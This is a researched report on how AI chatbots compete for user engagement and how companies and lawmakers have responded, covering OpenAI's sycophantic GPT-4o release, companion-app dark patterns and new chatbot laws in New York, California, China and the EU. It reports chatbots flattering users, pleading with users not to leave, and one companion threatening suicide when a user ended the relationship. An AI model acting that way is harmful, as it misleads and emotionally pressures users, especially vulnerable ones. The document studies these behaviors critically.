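OpenAI builds a ChatGPT update by testing many small changes separately and then combining the promising ones. For the update of April 25, 2025, these included changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much of the update's sycophancy came from the new signal.

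*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose which version of GPT-4o, its default model at the time, to release. Engineers made many versions, kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and those who had it were more likely to come back every day.

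The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH by hand and thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have supported their view, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The managers had good figures for HH and released it despite the team's concerns.

Complaints began at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late that Sunday, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day.

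In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A brief A/B test has the same weakness, because a compliment that pleases someone at first may annoy them a few days later. People in a small test also don't find out that everyone else is getting the same compliment.

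OpenAI therefore gave up a version that had made users more likely to return each day, without waiting for any rival to do the same. But it acted after public embarrassment, and the late-March version it restored was also too sycophantic, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to restore an older version because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. A binding limit on sycophancy would have forced OpenAI to separate the flattery from those improvements or delay both.

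The episode is good evidence that approval and return rates can outweigh the doubts of a company's own experts. Neither account links the release to a rival's actions, so the episode doesn't show that competition caused it. OpenAI promised afterward that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

### A safer model that some users found cold

OpenAI had some warning that heavy use was not always a good sign. With MIT researchers, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those with the worst mental and social outcomes used ChatGPT most. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so this doesn't show that the use harmed them. Even so, a company that chooses models by how many users return each day can't assume that its most frequent users are the best served.

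Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time, but such a small share of users has little effect on the average in an A/B test.

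GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. More than 170 mental health experts helped with a further update on October 3. OpenAI's own *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

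Some users said they felt they had lost a friend, and their complaints led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users can now choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The "Code Orange" over competitive pressure also came in October.

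Competition did play a part here, as the head of ChatGPT told the whole staff. Its effect is less certain. OpenAI didn't withdraw GPT-5 or the October safety update, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model can be friendly without giving false approval. The company may have satisfied the people who wanted warmth without undoing the safety work, or it may have loosened that work a little under pressure. Finding out which would require test results for the same model under each personality setting.

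The number of protesters is also unclear. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is hundreds of thousands of people. The figure understates how many preferred GPT-4o, because most users don't pay and could no longer select it.

### Advertising, and a promise not to have any

In 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, internal documents later projected that OpenAI would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, and on January 16, 2026, the company announced a test of advertisements in the United States. The test covered people on the free and $8-a-month plans.

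OpenAI set rules for the test. Advertisements would be labeled, separate from the answer, and absent near sensitive topics such as mental health. Advertisers would see overall results but not individual users' data. The company also repeated that it doesn't optimize ChatGPT for time spent. Users can check the labels, but the promise about time is harder to check, and advertising gives the company a reason to break it. The advertising business has grown so quickly that keeping the rules now costs OpenAI more than it did in January.

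Other providers have made different choices:

- **Anthropic** promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising. It argued that advertisements would give it a reason to maximize how long people stay and how often they return.
- **Google** shows advertisements alongside AI-generated answers in its search engine. In January 2026 it said it had no plans to put them in Gemini, its assistant.
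- **Meta** began in December 2025 to use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in every country.
- **xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, has an assistant called Grok. Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay for suggestions in its answers.

These statements date from particular months, and Altman's change of mind shows how little such statements bind a company. Anthropic also gives up less revenue by making its promise than OpenAI would, because it earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers. It even promoted the promise with Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbots that interrupt advice with sales pitches.

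A ban on advertisements inside conversations would restrict OpenAI but not Meta's method, since Meta can profit from a conversation by showing the advertisement elsewhere. OpenAI has no social network on the scale of Facebook to move its advertisements to. The ban could therefore shift revenue from one provider to another without reducing the use of private conversations to sell things.

### Did restraint cost users?

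ChatGPT's audience kept growing while OpenAI withdrew a flattering model, launched a cooler one and added advertisements. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The number reached 800 million by that autumn and passed a billion in 2026. It is unknown whether ChatGPT would have grown faster without these changes, because the whole market was expanding and the models were also getting much better.

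Totals like these also don't show when people move part of their use from one assistant to another. Suppose 1,000 people each send ten messages a week to ChatGPT and ten to Claude. If advertisements annoy them and they each move five of their ChatGPT messages to Claude, Claude's share of the messages rises from 50% to 75%, but both companies still report 1,000 weekly users. The *Beyond Benchmarks* survey found that using several assistants was common among active users, so partial switching is probably widespread.

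Anthropic's promise is no easier to evaluate, because the company released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the same week. Any rise in Claude's use that month could have come from the promise, the commercials or the model.

OpenAI's advertising is a better test, because the company introduced it in the United States months before many other countries. A researcher with data on several assistants could compare how free users' habits changed in countries that got advertisements early and those that got them late. If people in the early countries moved more of their messages to rivals, OpenAI lost users because of advertising. The comparison would work because OpenAI released the same models in both groups of countries at about the same time.

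### How companion apps keep and charge their users

Companion apps depend on attachment more directly than general assistants do. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) audited five of them in November 2025. The five were the most widely used apps, from a list of more than 130, that focus on simulated relationships and let users customize a character. A researcher signed up for each app, explored it for free, then bought in-app currency and a subscription. The researcher also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see how the app would try to bring a user back. Two people independently reviewed recordings of the free and paid stages and noted every "dark pattern", meaning an interface that benefits its designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it to.

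| App | Unclear, missing or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Daily reward for opening the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | No |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | Yes |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | No |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | Yes |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | Yes |

The team recorded 89 more patterns that didn't fit either category. The counts don't rank the apps, because an app with more screens has more places for a pattern to appear, and a tiny button for declining a subscription counts as much as a false claim. The two reviewers also disagreed about 12% of the uncategorized patterns, often over whether something was manipulation or ordinary marketing.

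All five apps sell their own currency, which obscures how much users are spending and leaves them with small balances that give them a reason to return. Linky places its daily reward on the subscription page, so users see the subscription offer when they collect it. Linky and Paradot give users currency for turning on notifications. Paradot tells users that their character is forming memories, then asks them to upgrade when they try to read those memories. Linky also has a game in which players spend currency on random cards, much like the loot boxes that Belgium tried to ban.

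Because of this mixture of charges, subscriptions may not make companies less interested in users' time. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a platform that charges a flat fee gains nothing from extra attention. The companion apps charge subscriptions, but they can still make money from another visit because they also sell currency, and HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement every time someone opens a chat. A rule based on the source of revenue would have to cover all the ways an app makes money, since an app with a subscription may earn a good deal from other sources.

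Rauh and colleagues also found crashes, muddled conversations and images well below the quality that the apps advertised. Persuasion may have crowded out quality, with companies building reward schemes instead of fixing the product, or small companies may have been unable to afford a better model whatever they spent on rewards. A single audit isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Repeating the audit after a ban on daily rewards would be more useful, particularly if it found fewer crashes and better conversations.

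When the researcher mentioned plans to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the characters expressed sadness or asked why. Nomi's character began its reply with "Wait, please don't go!" These were single messages from short sessions, but they resemble the goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

AI companions can put more pressure on users in longer relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, researchers interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Most of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study shows behavior that a walk-through lasting a day or two would miss, but it can't show how common that behavior is, because the researchers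 found participants through online communities and public posts about such relationships.

It is often unclear whether a company wanted its characters to behave this way, since a model can learn to plead from its training without anyone asking for it. Interface text is clearer evidence of what a company wanted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the message that Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, displayed in 2025 to people who were deleting their accounts. It warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared". The company could have removed that message in an afternoon, whereas training a model not to plead might take months and several failed attempts.

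### Character.AI's restriction on minors

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, then ended them in late November. Teenagers could still use the app to create things such as videos and stories. The company gave up a use that many of them valued, though its competitors had made no matching commitment. But it was also facing lawsuits over harm to minors, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy, so the decision is weak evidence of what a company would do without legal pressure.

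The teenagers had many alternatives. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 86 in 2024 and 16 in 2022. Some users could also have claimed to be adults, moved to a general assistant, or spent the time with friends. Character.AI can't distinguish all these outcomes from its own figures, because someone who moves to another chatbot and someone who spends the time with friends both disappear from its records. The restriction would count as a success if the user spent the time with friends, but as substitution by the user if they moved to another chatbot.

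Where people go probably depends on what they wanted from the chatbot. Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use and identified three types: people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a companion, and people who couldn't stop asking questions. The researchers suggest that replacing the chatbot with another activity may work better for the role-players. If so, a restriction may free some teenagers' time while sending the most attached ones to an app with fewer safeguards. This is only a hypothesis about Character.AI's users, because the posts predate the restriction and come from people who chose to write about a problem.

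Shortly before the restriction, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recommended that large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic agree with smaller platforms on a shared standard for teenagers, arguing that teenagers will find the weakest protections available. The weakness of such a joint limit is that it would not bind companies that don't sign the agreement.

Replika once ran on OpenAI's technology, and by 2020 some OpenAI employees were worried about how dependent its users had become. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that distress spread among those users when Replika began charging for erotic messages. The two companies parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Replika carried on, and four years later was one of the five large apps in the audit. A product can therefore survive a model developer's refusal to support it.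 Refusal would have more effect if every developer of suitable models joined in, but that is difficult to arrange now that anyone can download a capable model.

### What the written policies cover

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. It already discouraged sycophancy when the company released HH in April 2025, so the policy was not enough to prevent a release that contradicted it.

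The version that OpenAI (2025) published that October rules out using its models for manipulation or to undermine people's autonomy. It also gives outside developers wide freedom, because OpenAI expects those who restrict their users too much to be "less competitive in an open market". That may be true of apps that refuse too many requests, but competition doesn't protect users from apps that please them too well, because the market can reward those apps for a long time.

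In March 2026 OpenAI said that its Model Spec directs models to benefit users, and not to pursue revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This addresses engagement more directly than most company policies do. However, it is difficult to decide which time on the site benefits users, and OpenAI makes that judgment about its own product.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

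*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations nobody anticipated. The model should consider how a user might feel after learning more or thinking longer, and may point out, for example, that they could regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its guess about what they would decide as a decision they have already made. Anthropic's constitution applies a similar test to users' reliance on its models.

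Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Engagement raises many such cases. For example, someone who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night may be coping sensibly with a bad year or withdrawing from everyone they know, and one evening's transcript may not show which.

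The Spec's ability to restrain competition is limited. Most of its rules are defaults that developers and users can change, so the developer of a companion app can have an OpenAI model show users a good deal of affection. OpenAI also admits, as it did in the previous year's version, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

The Spec describes the model's behavior, but much of the competition for users happens elsewhere in the company. Managers set targets for daily users, designers decide when to send notifications, and staff use A/B tests to pick the version to release. OpenAI could train ten versions that followed the Spec equally well and still release the one that brought the most people back the next day.

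## The laws that now limit manipulative and engagement-seeking chatbots

In 2026 New York passed the most far-reaching American limit on persuasive chatbots. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, and from January 1, 2027, it will bar companies from giving minors a chatbot with any of twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including flattery. California relies more on default time limits, draft Chinese rules would restrict companies' design goals, and the European Union bans manipulation that is likely to cause serious harm. These rules were written to protect users, but they also change how providers can compete.

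### New York's twelve categories

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), usually called S9051B, applies to a chatbot with a design feature that does any of the following at any point in a conversation:

1. suggests that the chatbot is a human or living individual, real or fictional, or feels human emotions
2. claims or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure
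3. presents output as the chatbot's personal opinion or as an emotional appeal
4. flatters the user or is sycophantic
5. raises the user's emotions beyond directly answering a prompt
6. uses health or other personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago
7. deceives minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings
8. simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general adds by regulation
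9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
11. optimizes engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails
12. produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit material

Most of these rules don't require the state to prove that anyone suffered harm or that the company intended any. A company could still argue that an occasional compliment isn't a "design feature". That argument is somewhat plausible for sycophancy, which can emerge in training without anyone choosing it. A court would have to decide how often a chatbot must flatter users before the flattery counts as part of its design.

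The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the text doesn't define a violation. If 10,000 teenagers each receive a flattering reply, the maximum could be $250 million (one violation per teenager) or $25,000 (one violation for the feature). The attorney general can also ask a court to make a company give up its gains, including by destroying unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and losing a model could be worse for a large provider than the fine.

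### General assistants and users of unknown age

S9051B covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Press reports describe it more narrowly, as a law on companion chatbots.

Three kinds of chatbot are exempt: those for customer service; those for efficiency, research or technical help; and those that businesses use internally. The first two exemptions apply only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics. A coding tool that only answers questions about code is therefore exempt, but ChatGPT isn't, even for someone who only asks it about code.

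The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. A company still can't avoid the restrictions by never asking users their age, because it may offer an unsafe feature only if the user isn't a covered minor and it has used a permitted method to establish this. An adult who hasn't proved their age therefore gets the same restricted assistant as a child. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, companies may accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one method of checking, including one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them.

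The law firm Fox Rothschild says this shifts the burden toward checking age, despite the words "actual knowledge". The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier draft in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, calling the two standards contradictory.

Age checks could affect competition as much as the twelve categories do. Many people use several assistants, and someone who has proved their age to ChatGPT may not bother to prove it again to Claude. They would then compare a warm assistant that remembers them with a cooler one that must forget their personal details. The provider that checked their age first would have an advantage unrelated to the quality of its answers.

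### What would survive and what would go

New York's law most restricts tactics that depend on a pretended relationship. A companion chatbot that begs the user to stay because it needs them would break the rules on human emotions and emotional appeals, though begging tended to backfire in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. The most effective goodbye tactic in those experiments, hinting that the chatbot has more to offer, could remain legal with different wording. For example, a chatbot that ends a homework session by offering to show a faster method expresses no emotion and claims no relationship.

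The law also doesn't restrict much of the rest of engagement optimization. It doesn't mention daily rewards, in-app currencies or notifications. A notification that reads "I miss you" would be illegal, but "Your quiz is ready" would probably not be. The law doesn't mention advertising either. An assistant couldn't tell a teenager "I'd buy these headphones", because that is a personal opinion, but it could apparently say that the headphones are a good choice, even if the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation.

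Companies could also keep training models for retention. The eleventh category is the only one that mentions engagement, and it applies only when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. Read literally, it therefore restricts companies with few guardrails less than those with many. Companies seem likely to switch from affection to curiosity and rewards to retain users.

Several useful features might also disappear. A student who told an assistant on Monday that she has dyslexia would have to explain it again on Tuesday, and a boy with a peanut allergy could get recipes that ignore it. The text has no exception for safety, so an assistant apparently couldn't use a mention of self-harm on Monday to interpret Tuesday's conversation. But forgetting does benefit competition, because a teenager loses less by switching to a better assistant if no assistant can build up a personal history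 with them.

The restrictions would also limit role-play, so a language app couldn't play a French waiter and a history app couldn't speak as Abraham Lincoln. An assistant that calls itself "your math tutor" may be claiming a professional relationship, and telling a student "I think your second paragraph is stronger" may count as a personal opinion. Providers could easily rephrase many such sentences, but they would have more trouble telling whether "Well done" after a correct answer is flattery.

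One critic of New York's law, Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, also says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Because the penalties are so large, companies may remove harmless warmth from their chatbots to avoid breaking the law. The attorney general can issue rules that would settle some of the uncertainty, but companies have only 65 days between the law's signing and its start date.

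### California's time limits and defaults

California's first chatbot law, signed in October 2025, was much milder. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break.

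An earlier draft, shown in a comparison of versions on LegiPlex, would have required reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". That clause, which isn't in the enacted law, would have covered much of engagement optimization for users of every age.

In September 2026 California added a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that admit minors must do the following by default:

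- turn off memory of earlier conversations, with exceptions for safety, user preferences and, under certain conditions, users aged 16 and over
- turn off push notifications
- end a continuous session after one hour
- limit a minor to two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, asking for purchases to maintain the relationship, or using flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". A company that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the protections to everyone.

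SB 1119 would cover several things that New York's law does not. A chatbot's hint at goodbye could count as discouraging a break, whatever emotion it expresses. SB 1119 also bans advertising targeted with personal information from a child's chats, though it allows labelled ads based on interests the child expresses during the session. It also allows praise that a child has earned.

The two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it on ChatGPT could spend two more hours on Gemini. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, limits on each platform prevent business stealing only when the limits are close to the time people would choose to spend if nothing were addictive. Companies would still compete for the attention of every minor who uses their chatbots for less than two hours.

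Another clause may affect training. Unless the law separately authorizes another use, a company can use the personal information it collects from a child only as needed to provide a requested service, protect users or comply with the law. Training a model to predict whether a child will send another message doesn't obviously fit any of these purposes. No court has interpreted the clause yet, and a company might avoid it by removing all identifying details from the data.

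SB 1119 may also leave a temporary gap in the law. It deletes the older duties toward known minors, including the three-hour break reminder, but most of its replacements start on July 1, 2027. California laws usually take effect on January 1, and the bill sets no later date for the deletion, so state law may not require any break reminder for six months.

### China and the European Union

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The rules cover products that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, and they protect adults as well as children. The draft would bar providers from designing products to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It would also require providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and would bar those offering emotional companionship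 from obstructing users who want to leave.

A ban on design goals applies to the training objective, which the American laws mostly don't regulate. It would also cover new, unlisted tactics for keeping users from leaving when they say goodbye. But a company seldom writes "addiction" in its plans, and it could set a target for daily return visits whether it wanted to make a useful product or a compulsive one.

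Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they distort people's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's aim or its effect. Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

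Article 5 is a weak limit on everyday engagement tactics because of its harm requirement. One young adult interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a companion chatbot threaten suicide when they tried to end the relationship. In a case like that, a regulator could plausibly show that the threat impaired the user's decision and that serious harm was likely. The goodbye hint by itself would almost certainly not fall under Article 5, even if it worked on millions of people.

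The proposed Digital Fairness Act would fill part of this gap. It would give adults a right to switch off features likely to encourage compulsive use, without requiring proof of significant harm, and would apply to chatbots that companies sell to EU consumers. In the United States, the Addictive Design Act is also only a proposal, a bill in Congress that has not passed.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What an enforcer must show | Main penalty | Start |
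|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Minors and users of unchecked age | An unsafe feature and no adequate age check | $25,000 per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 243 | All users, with extras for known minors | A violation and an injury to the person suing | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine age | A missing safeguard, default or reasonable measure | $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | Mostly July 1, 2027 |
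| China's 2025 draft | All users, with extras for minors | A banned design goal or missing safeguard | Orders to correct or suspend the service | Not fixed in the draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | Distorted behavior and actual or likely significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | February 2, 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Consumers | A design that encourages compulsive use, or is likely to | 6% of worldwide turnover | Not yet law |

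### First responses

OpenAI backed SB 1119 and presented its new ChatGPT for Teens as already following the bill's approach (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*). OpenAI automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version has quizzes and a study mode, and OpenAI's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), also lists quiet hours and break reminders.

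The study tools are weak evidence of redirection, because OpenAI launched them before the law's duties began and might have built them anyway to win students. OpenAI reports that in any one week, almost 90% of ChatGPT's teenage users seek its help with studying, looking things up, practicing skills or getting work done. That category is broad enough to include almost any teenager, even one who also spends hours confiding in the assistant.

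OpenAI specifically defended memory, arguing that it helps ChatGPT detect concerning patterns and support longer learning projects. It praised SB 1119 for leaving room for responsible uses. Memory also makes users reluctant to switch to another assistant, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to defend it as well as a safety argument.

OpenAI hasn't always supported such laws. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that its lobbyists had opposed a similar bill before the company and Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, merged their competing ballot measures. Just before SB 1119 passed, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* says it is unclear whether OpenAI played any part in that change.

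No outcome data exist yet for the New York and California laws. New York's law and the main duties in California's SB 1119 have not taken effect. California's SB 243 has applied for eleven months, but nobody has published a study of how users responded. The reports it requires from July 2027 will include the number of referrals to crisis services, but not how much time users spend with chatbots or how many users providers lose.

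### Free speech

New York's law regulates what a chatbot says, which makes it vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A rule that permits neutral statements but bans opinions restricts speech based on its content, and American courts usually strike down such rules unless the government has a compelling reason and no narrower way to achieve its aim.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, challenged two other New York laws in November 2026. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced a suit against mandatory warning labels on social media, and Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, reported one against the state's law on addictive feeds. Neither suit targets S9051B, but the second could affect it, because S9051B appears to borrow its age-check methods from the law on feeds. If a court blocked those methods, companies would fall back on S9051B's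 own standard for reasonable checks.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's death, declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case. If other courts do treat it as speech, the state can argue that it is protecting children from deception. That argument is strong for the ban on claiming to be human, because false commercial claims get little protection, but weaker for restrictions on opinions and compliments. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, even though the ban was also meant to protect children.

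S9051B's effect on adults is another legal problem for the state. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornography websites because states may keep such material from minors. A court might not extend that reasoning to chatbot features such as remembering a user's birthday. S9051B has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the vaguest categories and leave the rest in force.

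California's limits on time and notifications are probably safer from legal challenge, because they apply regardless of what the chatbot says. They also cover engagement tactics that New York's list misses. Rules on design features other than words may therefore be easier to defend in court and harder to evade.

### Loss of helpful companionship

*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) quotes Governor Hochul as saying that minors will no longer have chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends. A lonely 17-year-old may lose something of value as a result, but Hochul wants such chatbots gone, at least for minors.

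The evidence that companions relieve loneliness comes from short studies, which don't establish how they affect teenagers over several years, so caution with minors is reasonable. But New York's law restricts unprompted questions about feelings as well as romance and false approval, so an assistant might have to ignore signs of distress that a decent teacher would ask about. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support restricting false approval more tightly than tone.

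Adults can keep a warm companion chatbot by proving their age. Some won't, because they distrust the company or don't want their identity attached to intimate conversations. The required anonymous or ID-free option helps only if people believe it protects their identity.

### Fifty sets of rules

By July 2026, twelve states had passed chatbot safety laws, according to LaCasse. Companies complain that the rules conflict. In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, written for a technology trade association, Sepe (2026) argued that New York's bill conflicted even with the state's earlier law on AI companions, which requires crisis procedures and regular notices to users. Sepe also asked for an age limit of 13 instead of 18.

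A company can comply with both New York and California on most points where their laws differ by following the stricter rule. For example, the same assistant could keep New York's restrictions on opinions and California's two-hour limit. The rules on memory come closer to conflicting. California requires companies to act on credible and imminent threats of suicide. Information from earlier conversations may make these threats easier to recognize, but New York forbids using it.

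If each state bans a different harmless feature, a chatbot that complies with every state's laws may be worse than any single legislature intended. A federal law could prevent this, but it might also replace strong state rules with a weak national one, much as Congress barred states from regulating cigarette advertising more strictly when it banned cigarette commercials.

### Who can afford to comply

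If an age-check system costs $2 million a year to run regardless of the number of users, a provider with 100 million users pays 2 cents per user a year, while a start-up with 100,000 users pays $20. The start-up also depends more on its assistant's personality, because it has no search engine or phone to put the assistant on.

The California State Assembly's *AB 2023*, an analysis of a companion bill to SB 1119, records the American Innovators Network's objection that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The enacted SB 1119 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from independent audits until 2032, but not from the time limits or the rules on conduct. That seems sensible, since many companion apps are small and a full exemption would send the most attached teenagers to them. New York's law makes no allowance for company size.

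Large firms may welcome a law because it burdens their smaller rivals, or because it ends a form of competition that no firm could quit on its own. Parsons (2026) gives the second explanation in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, arguing that companies that pay for safety controls prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 fits both explanations. Ending the exemption for smaller firms would raise rivals' costs without changing OpenAI's, so if the company took a position on that change, it would be easier to tell the two explanations apart.

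### Could providers agree on a limit themselves?

American providers that signed a pact to stop using persuasive tactics would take a serious legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone the agreement injures can sue for triple damages. Good intentions don't excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Court held that competitors can't justify a restraint of trade by arguing that competition is harmful.

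The nearest precedent is the National Association of Broadcasters' television code, which limited how many minutes of commercials its members showed and how many products one short commercial could promote. The Justice Department sued, and in 1982 a federal court found the limit on products illegal because it made advertisers buy more airtime. The association gave up its advertising limits in the settlement that followed, even though viewers may well have liked seeing fewer commercials. An agreement among AI providers to show at most two advertisements per conversation would look much the same, since it would restrict supply and could raise the price of each advertisement.

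A narrower pact would have a better chance in court. In 1999 the Supreme Court told a lower court to examine the effects of a dental association's advertising restrictions more carefully, partly because patients have trouble judging dental claims. Providers could argue that a ban on chatbots posing as humans or making users feel guilty for leaving helps users choose by quality. The agreement would be safest if it left out prices, advertising volume and hours of use, and let any company adopt the standard or go beyond it. Even then, a court would weigh its effects only after someone had sued.

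European law poses a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal standard, even though the companies had not fixed prices. AI providers that agreed to reach a certain score on a sycophancy test and then stop improving would be doing something comparable. EU law allows some restrictive agreements if consumers get a fair share of the benefits, but the companies have to prove it.

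Each provider can lawfully restrain itself, as Anthropic did by promising to keep Claude free of advertising. Providers can also jointly ask legislators for a binding rule, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961. That protection does not extend to a private pact they follow while waiting for the rule, which is why the cigarette companies asked Congress for an exemption.

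## How compliance could be measured

A ban on flattery or on goodbyes that make users feel guilty will change little unless someone can tell whether providers obey it. An inspector can examine an assistant's *inputs* (what the provider trains it to do and how it chooses between versions), its *outputs* (the messages it sends), or the *outcomes* for the people who use it. Training records can show what the provider was aiming for, but an inspector needs conversations to see what users receive and data on users to see whether it affected them.

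### Training records and release decisions

An inspector examining inputs would want the list of reward signals and their weights, the instructions for paid raters, and the test results that managers saw before each release. A signal such as Meta's heart emojis can serve as a proxy for retention, so the inspector has to find out what each signal does and not rely on its name.

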